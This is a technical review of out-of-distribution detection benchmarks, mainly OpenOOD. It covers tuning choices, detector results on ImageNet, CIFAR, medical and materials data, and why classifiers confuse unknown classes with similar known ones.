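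For the CIFAR datasets and Tiny ImageNet, three groups (near, mid and far) fitted best. SVHN fell into the mid group when CIFAR was the known data, although OpenOOD counts it as far. For ImageNet, two groups fitted best, as in OpenOOD. Three versions of CLIP ranked the datasets in mostly the same order, but the distance to class names varied too much between them to be reliable alone.

This removes the circularity for most detectors, but not entirely for those that use CLIP. The result also depends on whether one compares whole datasets or single images, as De la Jara and colleagues did for the older far-OOD suite. Two datasets can have different averages even if most of their images have a close match in the other.

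### Tuning on images from a test source

The tuning images for ImageNet come from OpenImage-O, one of the three far-OOD test sources, so the search favours settings that work on that kind of image. The no-overlap rule doesn't prevent this. On the CIFAR benchmarks, the tuning images come from Tiny ImageNet, a near-OOD source. The 2022 version also tuned on OpenImage-O but classed it as near-OOD, so the regrouping changed ImageNet's tuning data from near-OOD to far-OOD.

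Mondal and colleagues tested an alternative that needs no OOD images. They hid some of the known classes, retrained the classifier on the rest, and used photographs of the hidden classes in place of OOD images. For ImageNet-1K, they tried hiding between 50 and 300 classes, with five random selections for each number. They chose the settings that worked best on average and applied them to the original classifier.

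The comparison includes VRA and PLF, which have more adjustable settings than the other detectors. VRA has three and PLF has seven, and both reshape the features before scoring. The table gives AUROC on ImageNet-1K with a ResNet-50.

| Detector | Settings | Near-OOD, tuned on OpenImage-O | Near-OOD, tuned on hidden classes | Far-OOD, tuned on OpenImage-O | Far-OOD, tuned on hidden classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
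| ReAct | 1 | 77.38% | 77.44% | 93.67% | 92.64% |
| ASH | 1 | 78.17% | 78.22% | 95.74% | 95.26% |
| KNN | 1 | 71.10% | 71.48% | 90.18% | 89.93% |
| VRA | 3 | 77.75% | 75.29% | 94.89% | 91.85% |
| PLF | 7 | 76.82% | 78.08% | 95.27% | 91.90% |

Tuning on hidden classes lowered every far-OOD score and slightly raised four of the five near-OOD scores. On ImageNet-200, it again lowered all five far-OOD scores, while the results on the CIFAR benchmarks were mixed. The drops in far-OOD scores would be expected if OpenImage-O favours the far group. Settings chosen on the retrained classifiers may also not quite suit the original one, which could explain why VRA got worse on both groups.

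On ImageNet-1K, the choice of tuning images doesn't change the score of any detector with a single setting by much more than a point. It matters more for PLF, whose gap between far-OOD and near-OOD shrinks from 18.5 points to 13.8. PLF also rises from fourth to second place on near-OOD, while VRA falls from second to fourth. A ranking that includes detectors with several settings therefore partly reflects the choice of tuning images.

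Poor tuning data can reduce performance much more. Mondal and colleagues also tuned KNN on random noise, and its AUROC on iNaturalist was 63.8%, compared with 86.4% when they tuned it on ImageNet photographs with small changes designed to mislead the classifier. Both versions used the same backbone and scoring rule, and differed only in the number of neighbours.

OpenOOD's procedure is much better than tuning on the test images, and it's reasonable to assume an operator can collect some irrelevant photographs. It's less realistic to assume these photographs will come from the same source as the unknown images the system later receives. Hiding known classes avoids that assumption, but it requires training the classifier many more times, which would take a lot of compute for large models.

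### The evaluator and the leaderboard

OpenOOD's evaluator is a program that takes a trained network, the network's image preprocessing, and the names of a benchmark and a detector. It downloads the test images, applies the detector and returns the metrics. The project also publishes trained networks, including three ResNet-18 classifiers for each of the smaller benchmarks, so that researchers can compare scoring rules on the same networks.

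The OpenOOD README lists the automatic hyperparameter search as off by default. Someone who runs a detector with hyperparameters chosen for another network may get a valid score for those hyperparameters, but has not followed the full tuning procedure.

The leaderboard at OpenOOD's *A standardized benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) has a separate table for each of the six benchmarks. To add a method, its authors open a request on GitHub and fill in a template.

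The leaderboard accepts only v1.5 results. *CombOOD results for OpenOOD Leadboard* (rmagesh148, 2024) is a May 2024 request to add results for CombOOD, a detector that rmagesh148 co-developed. A maintainer first asked for a file of scores, then noticed that the results came from the old benchmarks, which still used MNIST as an OOD set for ImageNet. He asked the CombOOD team to run the tests again, including those on CIFAR, where the changes were smaller.

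This check caught an error that would have made the entry not comparable with the others. But the authors ran their own tests and didn't have to contribute the detector's code to OpenOOD, so a place on the leaderboard doesn't mean that the maintainers reproduced the result.

The code has changed more recently than the benchmarks. By June 2026, the *OpenOOD* README listed more than 60 methods, including newer post-hoc detectors such as SCALE and AdaSCALE. It also listed an added source of altered ID images, ImageNet-ES. The latest release was still v1.5 from June 2023, and the near-OOD and far-OOD sets for the four main benchmarks were unchanged. Zhang and colleagues had planned a second version covering object detection, image segmentation and text.

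Researchers still use the v1.5 rules. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) adopts the separate tuning images and the ban on shared OOD classes. *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (2026) uses OpenOOD's trained CIFAR networks, its near and far groups and its tuning procedure, and adds a group of "extreme-OOD" datasets. De la Jara and colleagues chose v1.5 over the older four-source ImageNet suite to avoid problems such as duplicate images. Version 1.5 leaves out SUN and Places but keeps iNaturalist and the contaminated Textures set.

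## OpenOOD results and how far they carry over

On ImageNet-1K with a ResNet-50, the detectors that came after maximum softmax probability (MSP) improved far-OOD detection much more than near-OOD detection. The MSP, ReAct and ASH results below come from Zhang and colleagues. *Scaling for Training Time and Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection Enhancement* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) followed the same protocol to test a newer detector, SCALE, and a training method, ISH. AugMix, another training method, shows the network randomly altered and blended copies of each photograph. The last two columns give the share of MSP's shortfall from 100% that each combination removed.

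| Detector and training | Near-OOD AUROC | Far-OOD AUROC | Near shortfall removed | Far shortfall removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 76.02% | 85.23% | – | – |
| ReAct | 77.38% | 93.67% | 6% | 57% |
| ASH | 78.17% | 95.74% | 9% | 71% |
| ASH, AugMix training | 82.16% | 96.05% | 26% | 73% |
| SCALE | 81.36% | 96.53% | 22% | 77% |
| SCALE, AugMix training | 83.55% | 95.99% | 31% | 73% |
| SCALE, ISH training | 84.01% | 96.79% | 33% | 78% |

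For ASH, the calculation is

far-OOD: (14.77 − 4.26) / 14.77 = 71%,

near-OOD: (23.98 − 21.83) / 23.98 = 9%.

Methods can't realistically score 100% on the near group, because about 42% of the SSB-hard images show a known class. The near-OOD percentages therefore probably understate how much of the possible progress was made, but this contamination can't easily explain the difference between 9% and 71%.

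The imbalance also appears across detectors. Of the 18 other post-hoc detectors that Zhang and colleagues ran on this backbone, 14 beat MSP on far-OOD but only six beat it on near-OOD. These counts fit their suggestion that near-OOD progress was slower partly because researchers had mostly designed and tested their methods on far-OOD images.

Going from ASH to SCALE with ISH training removes 27% of the remaining near-OOD shortfall and 25% of the remaining far-OOD shortfall. Xu and colleagues got better results for ASH than Zhang and colleagues did (79.63% near-OOD and 96.47% far-OOD), and starting from Xu and colleagues' figures, the reductions are 22% and 9%. With either set of figures, near-OOD detection stopped falling behind far-OOD detection by this measure after ASH, though it had much more room left to improve.

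The group averages also hide differences between test sets. SCALE scores 77.4% on SSB-hard and 85.4% on NINCO, the two near-OOD sets, and 94.0% on OpenImage-O, 97.6% on Textures and 98.0% on iNaturalist, the far-OOD sets. Its NINCO score is about as far from its SSB-hard score as from its score on OpenImage-O, the hardest far-OOD set.

### Scaling the features

Xu and colleagues separately tested ASH's two steps, zeroing the smaller features and scaling up the rest. Zeroing alone made detection worse, and removing more features made it worse still. Scaling alone improved detection. SCALE therefore keeps all the features and multiplies each of them by exp(r), where

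r = (sum of all features) / (sum of the largest 15% of features).

Suppose the features of images A and B both add up to 20. The largest features add up to 10 in A and 16 in B, so r is 2 for A and 1.25 for B, and SCALE multiplies their features by 7.4 and 3.5. If both images had a top logit of 5, SCALE would raise it to about 37 for A and 17 for B, ignoring the constants that the last layer adds. The energy score would then mark B as more unusual, although both images had the same top logit before scaling. Because SCALE multiplies every feature of an image by the same factor, it left the classifier's accuracy at 76.18%, while ASH lowered it to 75.51%.

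This works if known images tend to look like A, with less of their total concentrated in the largest features. Xu and colleagues derived that property by assuming that the features' mean is larger relative to their spread for known images than for unknown ones. Guglielmo and Masana (2026), in *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection*, checked this assumption on OpenOOD's four main benchmarks and found that it failed on three. On those three, zeroing features separated known from unknown images better than scaling did over a wide range of settings. SCALE's success on ImageNet-1K may therefore be due to a property of one network's features.

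ISH uses the same ratio during training. It trains an already trained ResNet-50 for ten more passes through the data and scales each image's features when calculating the update to the last layer, so images with a high r influence the update more. This raises SCALE's near-OOD score from 81.36% to 84.01%. Xu and colleagues also ran ten more passes of ordinary training, which raised the score to 82.67%, so about half of the gain comes from the extra training alone.

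AugMix with SCALE comes within half a point of ISH on near-OOD but needs 180 passes instead of 100. Zhang and colleagues suggest that more varied training images teach a network to rely on features of the class rather than incidental ones. However, the six methods they tried for altering training images gave mixed results. All six raised ASH's near-OOD score on ImageNet-1K (one by only 0.04 points), but five lowered its far-OOD score. On ImageNet-200, only AugMix raised the near-OOD score.

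### Has anyone beaten 84%?

It isn't clear that anyone has improved on the 2023 near-OOD result with this backbone. *AdaSCALE* (2025) introduces a detector that adapts the scaling to each image, and reports a 5.8% relative gain in near-OOD AUROC over SCALE on an ISH-trained ResNet-50. But it lists SCALE at 76.4% on that network, where Xu and colleagues measured 84.0%, so the gain brings AUROC to about 81%, still below the 2023 result. The two papers' figures for the same detector and training method differ by 7.6 points, nearly as much as the gap between MSP and the best entry in the table.

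SCALE also ranked first on the ordinary ResNet-50 in Guglielmo and Masana's 2026 comparison of eight methods, with an AUROC of 90.4% over the OpenOOD test sets, against 86.6% for their own method, RAS. RAS sorts an image's features by size and replaces each one with the average value at that position among known images. It was more stable across four other ImageNet networks, scoring between 81% and 85%, while SCALE fell to between 59% and 69%. Some of these networks produce negative features, which can cancel out positive ones in the sums that SCALE divides. The ResNet-50 ranking was therefore a poor guide to the other classifiers, even though they were trained on the same 1,000 classes.

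### The gap on CIFAR and ImageNet

Near-OOD images are not always harder to detect than far-OOD images. The table gives Zhang and colleagues' near-OOD and far-OOD AUROC for MSP and relative Mahalanobis distance. The backbone is a ResNet-50 for ImageNet-1K and a ResNet-18 for the other datasets.

| Known data | MSP, near | MSP, far | Relative Mahalanobis, near | Relative Mahalanobis, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
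| CIFAR-10 | 88.03% | 90.73% | 89.80% | 92.20% |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.27% | 77.76% | 80.15% | 82.92% |
| ImageNet-200 | 83.34% | 90.13% | 82.57% | 88.06% |
| ImageNet-1K | 76.02% | 85.23% | 76.99% | 86.38% |

On CIFAR-100, MSP is 2.5 points better on near-OOD than on far-OOD. Energy and ODIN also do slightly better on near-OOD, but relative Mahalanobis distance does not. Whether near-OOD or far-OOD is harder therefore depends on the detector as well as the images. Nothing in ordinary training makes the classifier less confident about handwritten digits than about an unfamiliar animal, even though a person can easily see that a digit belongs to none of the CIFAR-100 classes.

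The gap is two to three points on CIFAR-10 and much larger on both ImageNet benchmarks, where Zhang and colleagues used detector scores to form the groups. The benchmarks also differ in image size and other respects, so the grouping rule may not explain the whole difference. Still, a nine-point gap on ImageNet-1K shouldn't be taken as the normal effect of similarity between classes.

### No single winner

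No method led on all of OpenOOD's benchmarks, and some reversals between benchmarks are large. The table compares near-OOD AUROC on the smallest and largest benchmarks and includes two methods that change the training. RotPred trains the network to predict an image's rotation as well as its class. LogitNorm keeps the overall size of the logits fixed during training, so the network can't become more confident simply by making them all larger.

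| Method | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|
| RotPred | 92.68% | 76.52% |
| LogitNorm | 92.33% | 74.62% |
| KNN | 90.64% | 71.10% |
| MSP | 88.03% | 76.02% |
| ReAct | 87.11% | 77.38% |
| ASH | 75.27% | 78.17% |

KNN, the best post-hoc detector on CIFAR-10, trails MSP by five points on ImageNet-1K, while ASH, the best on ImageNet-1K, trails MSP by almost 13 points on CIFAR-10. Zhang and colleagues attribute this partly to researchers having developed the methods using inconsistent evaluations. They also suggest that the more complicated training methods may need larger networks or longer training to work on ImageNet.

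Detector rankings differ even between the two ImageNet benchmarks. On ImageNet-200, which has the same OOD images as ImageNet-1K, ASH was the best post-hoc detector on far-OOD (93.90%) but slightly worse than MSP on near-OOD (82.38% against 83.34%). Temperature scaling, which only divides the logits by a constant before the softmax, had the best post-hoc near-OOD score there, 83.69%.

MOS is another example. With a different backbone, it cut the average error almost in half on the four-source suite that Huang and Li built for it. But in the v1.5 results on a ResNet-50, it scored 72.85% on near-OOD and 82.75% on far-OOD, below MSP on both.

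For an engineer using this leaderboard, the benchmark with the closest known classes and backbone is more useful than the overall averages. A lead of one or two points is weak evidence that a method is better. The ImageNet-1K results come from a single trained network, so they don't show how much the scores would change with another training run.

### When outlier exposure helps

The gain from Outlier Exposure depends on the OOD images it trains on. These are the results from Zhang and colleagues, with the change from MSP in parentheses.

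| Known data | Near-OOD AUROC | Far-OOD AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.82% (+6.8) | 96.00% (+5.3) |
| CIFAR-100 | 88.30% (+8.0) | 81.41% (+3.7) |
| ImageNet-200 | 84.84% (+1.5) | 89.02% (−1.1) |

Outlier Exposure has the best near-OOD score on all three benchmarks. On CIFAR-100, its near-OOD gain is more than twice its far-OOD gain, and several methods that don't use outliers beat it on far-OOD. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the resemblance between TIN-597, the training outliers for CIFAR, and Tiny ImageNet, one of the two near-OOD test sets. The network learns a boundary between the known classes and these particular outliers, so a test image that resembles the outliers falls on the correct side, but the network learns little about where a handwritten digit should fall.

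Training outliers that resemble the OOD test images don't always make Outlier Exposure effective. In OpenOOD's first version, the outliers shared classes with the test images, but Outlier Exposure did worse than MSP on near-OOD for CIFAR-10.

On ImageNet-200, the training outliers and SSB-hard both come from the ImageNet database, yet the near-OOD gain is only 1.5 points. MCD, which also trains on outliers, did worse than MSP on CIFAR-100 with the same extra images.

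In *BootOOD*, Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025) object that a collected outlier set rarely matches the OOD images a system will meet. They also worry that training a classifier to accommodate outliers can make it worse at classification. In OpenOOD's results, Outlier Exposure lowers accuracy by only about half a percentage point on each benchmark, but UDG, another method that uses outliers, lowers it from 86.4% to 68.1% on ImageNet-200.

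*BootOOD* avoids collected outliers by mixing the features of two images from different known classes,

h = λh₁ + (1 − λ)h₂,

where λ is a random number between 0 and 1. A small extra output learns that these mixtures should lie closer to the centre of the feature space than real known images do. The idea is that near-OOD images tend to fall between known classes. The paper reports results competitive with outlier exposure on CIFAR and ImageNet-200. Whether this helps with a particular unknown class depends on whether that class really does fall between known ones, and a fur seal might instead land right on top of sea lion.

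### Medical images

OpenOOD's main benchmarks all use everyday photographs or small pictures of objects. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025) is a suite for medical images with three sets of known data: tissue slides (MIDOG), video frames from endoscopy (PhaKIR) and brain MRI scans (OASIS-3). Each has its own near-OOD and far-OOD sets. One of PhaKIR's near-OOD sets, for example, is Cholec80, another collection of surgical video.

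*Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* compares 23 detectors on these tasks and on ImageNet-1K. They include the paper's own detector, PRISM, which joins features from several layers into one vector before measuring distances. Another, MDSEns, measures Mahalanobis distance separately at several layers and adds the results using weights it learns from example OOD images. The AUROC values below are averages over all the OOD groups in each task.

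| Detector | ImageNet-1K | Tissue slides | Endoscopy | Brain MRI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 77.9% | 64.2% | 40.0% | 69.2% |
| Energy | 41.7% | 66.5% | 32.9% | 65.8% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 88.6% | 51.3% | 53.7% | 83.7% |
| Mahalanobis | 89.8% | 78.1% | 73.7% | 98.7% |
| MDSEns | 54.4% | 96.9% | 98.5% | 99.9% |
| PRISM | 90.0% | 92.0% | 92.6% | 100.0% |

The ImageNet column is useful only for comparisons within this paper. It lists Energy at 41.7%, while Zhang and colleagues, also using a ResNet-50, measured 75.9% for Energy on near-OOD and 89.5% on far-OOD.

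Relative Mahalanobis distance is one of the best detectors on ImageNet in this comparison, but it is close to chance on tissue slides and endoscopy. MDSEns is close to chance on ImageNet but has the best medical average of all 23 detectors. Energy is worse than chance on endoscopy, where it scores a random OOD frame as more typical than a random known frame about two times out of three.

Across all 23 detectors, the rank correlation between the ImageNet score and the average medical score is about 0.42, or 0.56 without MDSEns. Choosing a medical detector by its ImageNet score is better than choosing at random, but it would have missed the best one.

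MDSEns also had the advantage of calibration on OOD images, which no other detector in the comparison needed. Its learned weights favoured shallow layers on some tissue-slide tests, intermediate layers on endoscopy and deep layers on ImageNet. Even switching the calibration images between SSB-hard and NINCO changed the best weights. An operator without representative OOD images couldn't count on getting the scores in the table. PRISM needs no OOD images, and its average over the three medical tasks is 94.9%, compared with 98.4% for MDSEns.

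### Seventeen known datasets

De la Jara and colleagues tested transfer more directly by changing the known data and keeping the backbone fixed. They ran seven detectors on CLIP with 17 known datasets, including bird species, food, satellite images and line drawings. For each run they drew 2,400 images from the known dataset and 1,500 OOD images from OpenOOD's ImageNet test sets. The table gives FPR@95 (lower is better) for four of the detectors on some of the datasets.

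| Known data | Maximum logit | MCM | Mahalanobis | NegLabel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K | 75% | 61% | 96% | 47% |
| CUB-200 (birds) | 2% | 23% | 2% | 2% |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 61% | 98% | 0% | 38% |
| Quickdraw (line drawings) | 40% | 97% | 0% | 45% |
| Infograph (infographics) | 100% | 87% | 81% | 49% |
| CIFAR-100 | 65% | 83% | 39% | 89% |
| MNIST (digits) | 24% | 32% | 0% | 70% |
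| Average of 16 datasets | 51.3% | 55.8% | 34.9% | 36.5% |

Each of the seven detectors has an error above 80% on at least one of the 16 datasets. Mahalanobis distance has the best average but accepts 96% of the OOD images on ImageNet-1K. NegLabel is the best of the seven on ImageNet-1K but the worst on CIFAR-100 and MNIST. The average excludes a texture dataset because some of the OOD images come from the same collection.

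De la Jara and colleagues trace the reversals to two kinds of information in CLIP's scores. "Level" is how strongly the image matches its best class name. "Sharpness" is how far that match stands out from the average match. MCM uses only sharpness. With K class names, similarities ℓ and a high temperature T, its score is approximately

1/K + (max ℓ − mean ℓ) / (KT),

so raising every similarity by the same amount changes nothing. Maximum logit uses only the level.

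A photograph of a bird matches all 200 bird names fairly well, so its match scores are high even if no name stands out. That suits maximum logit, which has an error of 2% on the birds, compared with 23% for MCM. A typical ImageNet photograph matches one of 1,000 very different names much better than the rest, which suits MCM. With satellite images and line drawings, no class name stands out, and MCM does no better than guessing.

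NegLabel also depends on its list of extra words. Its selection procedure is supposed to adapt the list to the known classes, but in this test the lists for other datasets shared about 90% or more of their words with the ImageNet list. Those words cover the things in ImageNet-like OOD photographs well but helped little with digits, where NegLabel's error was 38 points higher than MCM's.

Replacing CLIP with another model trained on images and text changed the results again. A follow-up tested five detectors with three such models, and the best detector differed between models on seven of 13 known datasets or groups of datasets. In most cases, the best detector's lead was too large to be explained by chance.

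These are harsh tests of transfer, but they aren't near-OOD tests. When the known images are line drawings and the OOD images are photographs, a detector can separate them by style, which probably explains the 0% error for Mahalanobis distance. De la Jara and colleagues also didn't remove OOD images that happen to show a known class, so some decisions counted as errors may be correct. This makes the absolute error rates hard to interpret, but it matters less for comparing detectors, since all of them were tested on the same images.

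De la Jara and colleagues' remedy, CEG, converts level, sharpness and an existing detector's score into percentiles among known images, then uses the lowest, so an image that looks atypical in any one respect can be rejected. On five OpenOOD tasks, CEG lowered MCM's average FPR@95 from 42.6% to 30.5%. It also reduced the difference between the best and worst of five detectors from 30 points to three, so the choice of detector mattered much less. However, they had developed CEG on smaller samples from the same five tasks. When they applied it unchanged to a different model, SigLIP2, the average error still fell, but the error on both ImageNet tasks rose.

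### Materials

In *MOOD*, Yu, Pasarkar and Dieng (2026) applied post-hoc detectors to graph neural networks instead of image classifiers. These networks represent a crystal as atoms connected by links and predict one of its physical properties. Researchers use them to screen candidate materials, and a bad prediction can waste an expensive simulation or experiment.

The benchmark combines five properties, four network designs and 15 ways of dividing materials into two groups, such as oxides and non-oxides or cubic and non-cubic crystals. The larger group supplies the training data and the smaller one is OOD. Yu and colleagues dropped combinations with too few OOD materials, which left 264 settings, and trained each network three times.

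All 15 detectors had a median AUROC within one point of the 50% expected from guessing. The best, which compares the direction of a material's features with that of its nearest training example, had a mean AUROC of 53.1% and exceeded 55% in only 13.5% of the settings. These networks predict a number rather than a class, so they don't produce class probabilities or logits. Yu and colleagues therefore had to leave out scores such as MSP and adapt others, such as ViM, which they used without the part that relies on logits.

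To test whether the features contained any usable information, they trained a linear classifier on examples labelled as known or OOD. A real detector wouldn't have those labels. The table gives the mean AUROC for each property.

| Property | Classifier trained with OOD labels | Best detector | Average of 15 detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refractive index | 59.9% | 56.9% | 52.2% |
| Shear modulus | 60.0% | 56.0% | 52.4% |
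| Bulk modulus | 49.4% | 50.5% | 50.4% |
| Formation energy | 50.0% | 50.2% | 50.0% |
| Phonon frequency | 49.9% | 50.6% | 50.2% |

For the last three properties, even the classifier with labels did no better than chance, so a better scoring rule on the same features would be unlikely to help. For the first two, it found a clear difference in some settings, with an AUROC close to 100% in a few. Yu and colleagues blame the detectors for missing this information, but the best detector is only three to four points behind the classifier on average, so the features account for most of the shortfall there too.

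They suggest that a network keeps only the information useful for its prediction. Bulk modulus, which measures resistance to compression, depends largely on density and the average stiffness of the bonds, so the network may discard details of composition that would identify an unfamiliar material. In the input, known and OOD materials often differed substantially in chemical composition, even where the trained features did not reflect the difference.

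Some of these failures may be harmless. The networks made larger errors on the OOD materials in only 153 of the 264 settings. In the other 111, an operator who cares about accurate predictions had little reason to reject the OOD materials as a group. Within the 153, detection improved as the errors grew. For the best detector, the fitted AUROC rises by about 18 points with each doubling of the ratio of OOD error to error on known materials, although the trend explains less than half of the variation between settings.

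## Why classifiers confuse unknown classes with similar known ones

The networks in the materials benchmark seemed to keep only the information they needed for their predictions. This is also the usual explanation for near-OOD errors in image classifiers. Training favors features that separate the known classes. If an unknown class shares those features with a known class, the network represents their images similarly, and a detector that uses the features or logits has little information to distinguish them.

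In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a ResNet-18 to 95% accuracy on three CIFAR-10 classes (airplanes, cats and trucks), then tested it on dogs. The dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with the cats', and Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of only 53.7%. Fur is enough to tell a cat from a truck, and dogs also have fur, so training did not reward the network for learning how a dog's snout differs from a cat's.

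### From a photograph of a dog to its MSP

Suppose a network for these three classes has only three features, which respond to fur, wings and wheels. Its last layer doubles each feature to get the logits for cat, airplane and truck.

| Image | Features (fur, wings, wheels) | Logits (cat, airplane, truck) | MSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical cat | 3.0, 0.2, 0.3 | 6.0, 0.4, 0.6 | 99.2% |
| Cat in poor light | 2.5, 0.4, 0.3 | 5.0, 0.8, 0.6 | 97.3% |
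| Dog | 2.8, 0.3, 0.4 | 5.6, 0.6, 0.8 | 98.5% |

Any MSP threshold that accepts both cats also accepts the dog. The maximum logit doesn't help, since the dog's (5.6) is higher than the second cat's (5.0). Distance doesn't help either, because the dog's features are closer to the typical cat's (0.24) than the second cat's are (0.54). The photograph shows the dog's snout clearly, but none of the three features encodes it. When two images have identical features, every scoring rule that uses only those features gives them the same score.

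This explanation implies that difficulty depends on which classes the network had to separate during training. A network trained on more than a hundred dog breeds has to learn about snouts and ears, which should make it better at telling dogs from cats. But training on ImageNet-1K doesn't require the network to separate sea lions from fur seals, which were among the hardest classes in NINCO.

Overlap doesn't account for all the errors. Li and colleagues also measured how much performance detectors lose by misusing features that contain the necessary information. They tested two ResNets and two ViTs trained on ImageNet-1K, using OOD images from iNaturalist, Textures and the near-OOD set ImageNet-OOD. For each pairing of model and OOD dataset, they trained a linear classifier, which they call an oracle, on labelled examples of known and OOD features. They attribute the oracle's errors to features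 that look the same for known and unknown images.

In the next experiment, restricting Mahalanobis distance to between 32 and 256 directions in the feature space, chosen using the OOD images, raised AUROC by more than ten points on average. For the ViTs, it closed nearly the whole gap to the oracle. The features therefore contained much of the information needed to detect the OOD images, but irrelevant variation masked it in the ordinary distance.

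An operator can't use this method, because the best directions depend on the OOD images. With the smaller ViT, the 32 directions chosen for ImageNet-OOD improved detection on that set but made it worse on Textures and iNaturalist.

### Relative Mahalanobis distance

Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, proposed a way to discount irrelevant directions without any OOD images. Let z be an image's features, μ_k the average features of class k, and Σ a matrix that describes how training images vary around their class averages. The Mahalanobis distance to class k is

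MD_k(z) = (z − μ_k)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_k),

and the detector's score is the smallest of these distances.

The relative version also fits a single background Gaussian to all the training images, ignoring their labels. With μ₀ as the overall average and Σ₀ as the variation around it, the distance to the background is

MD₀(z) = (z − μ₀)ᵀ Σ₀⁻¹ (z − μ₀),

and the new score is

RMD(z) = min_k [MD_k(z) − MD₀(z)].

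A high value again means unusual.

An example with two features shows how this can reverse a ranking. The first feature separates two equally common known classes, with means at (−1, 0) and (1, 0). The second, which might be brightness, is unrelated to the class. Within each class, both features have a standard deviation of 0.25 (a variance of 0.0625). In the background Gaussian, the first feature's variance rises to 1.0625 because it includes the difference between the classes, while the second's stays at 0.0625.

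Image A belongs to a known class but is unusually bright, with features (1, 0.75). Image B belongs to an unknown class and has features (1.5, 0).

| Image | Distance to nearest class | Distance to background | Relative distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (known) | 0.75² / 0.0625 = 9.00 | 1² / 1.0625 + 9.00 = 9.94 | −0.94 |
| B (unknown) | 0.5² / 0.0625 = 4.00 | 1.5² / 1.0625 = 2.12 | 1.88 |

The ordinary distance ranks the known image as more unusual than the unknown one, and the relative distance reverses this order. Brightness adds 9 to both of image A's distances, so it cancels out in the relative distance.

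The correction also discards evidence that might matter. An extremely bright image at (1, 5) would have an ordinary distance of 400 but a relative distance of −0.94, the same as image A. If an unknown class falls exactly on the average of a known class, neither version can detect it.

The problem gets worse with more features. Ren and colleagues simulated 1,024 features, of which only the first depended on the class. On that feature, the known classes were centred at −1 and 1 and the unknown ones at −3 and 3, all with a standard deviation of 0.25. An unknown image is therefore about eight standard deviations from the nearest known class, which adds about 64 to its distance. But the other 1,023 features add about 1,023 to every image's distance, with a standard deviation of about 45. Because of this random variation, the ordinary distance reached an AUROC of only 83.1%, while the relative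 distance reached 100%.

This simulation also shows a weakness in Li and colleagues' oracle. The unknown images lie on both sides of the known ones, so a linear classifier would do no better than chance, even though perfect detection is possible. The oracle's shortfall, which Li and colleagues call irreducible, is therefore not a strict limit on detectors that use distances.

Ren and colleagues found a similar pattern in a real network, with CIFAR-100 as the known data and CIFAR-10 as the OOD data. The 120 directions with the most variation separated known from unknown images, and the remaining directions hardly did. The table gives AUROC for networks trained from scratch. The genomics test uses DNA sequences from 10 known and 60 unknown bacterial classes.

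| Known data and OOD data | Mahalanobis | Relative Mahalanobis | MSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | 74.9% | 81.0% | 80.1% |
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 88.5% | 89.7% | 89.3% |
| Genomics | 53.1% | 69.0% | 66.5% |

Relative Mahalanobis distance improves on the ordinary Mahalanobis distance by as much as 16 points, but it beats MSP by less than a point on the two image tests. On near-OOD images, it mostly made up for the ordinary distance's poor performance.

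The correction can also be unnecessary. After Ren and colleagues fine-tuned a ViT on CIFAR-100, the ordinary distance scored 94.4% against CIFAR-10 and the relative distance scored 93.1%. They suggest that fine-tuning on labels had already removed most of the irrelevant variation. Consistent with this, the same ViT scored 67.2% with the ordinary distance and 79.9% with the relative distance before fine-tuning.

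Later work has changed other parts of the formula. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) adjusts the covariance matrix. With a ResNet-18, this raised average AUROC on OpenOOD's near-OOD tests from 68.8% with the ordinary distance to 79.8%. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, rescale every feature vector to the same length. *MahaVar* (2026) builds on their version and uses the spread of an image's distances to all the classes as well as the smallest distance. These methods can make better use of the features, but they can't make a distinction that the network never learned.

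### Is a better classifier enough?

If the features are the bottleneck, training a better classifier might be the most direct solution. Vaze and colleagues found strong support for this in the correlation between a network's accuracy on known classes and its AUROC. The correlation was 0.95 across the small open-set benchmarks. On ImageNet, with many different architectures, it was 0.88 for the hard unknown classes and 0.63 for the easy ones. Within the ResNet family, it was at least 0.99 for both.

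Calibration may explain why more accurate classifiers are better at detecting unknown classes. A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right about 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence. Standard training would produce a calibrated classifier given unlimited data, and a network with a lower test error is presumably closer to that ideal. Its low confidence should therefore be a better sign that an input belongs to an unknown class.

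This argument has a gap, because calibration concerns images of known classes. The toy network could be perfectly calibrated on cats, airplanes and trucks and still assign 98.5% confidence to its prediction for a dog.

The correlation of 0.95 also pools datasets of very different difficulty. Accuracy and AUROC are both high on a digit dataset and both lower on Tiny ImageNet, and this alone would produce a correlation. Vaze and colleagues provide better evidence by improving the training of one network on Tiny ImageNet, after which its AUROC rose along with its accuracy. The ResNet result is also more convincing than the pooled correlation, though it covers only a few networks with similar training.

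Xiong, Xu and Yao (2025), in *Diagnosing Pretrained Models for Out-of-distribution Detection*, found a clear counterexample in torchvision, the library that supplies OpenOOD's ResNet-50. Torchvision has published two sets of weights for many of its networks, and the newer set was trained longer and with more data augmentation. The table compares the two sets on ImageNet-1K, using the maximum logit as the score.

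| Backbone | Accuracy, old to new | Near-OOD AUROC, old to new | Far-OOD AUROC, old to new |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.2% to 80.9% | 76.5% to 69.2% | 89.6% to 76.5% |
| Wide ResNet-50 | 78.5% to 81.6% | 78.7% to 66.6% | 89.0% to 68.3% |
| RegNet | 80.4% to 83.0% | 78.6% to 72.1% | 88.1% to 78.4% |
| MobileNetV2 | 71.9% to 72.2% | 72.0% to 73.9% | 88.7% to 80.7% |

The newer ResNet-50 is almost five points more accurate but seven points worse on near-OOD. MobileNetV2 is an exception on near-OOD, though its far-OOD score also fell.

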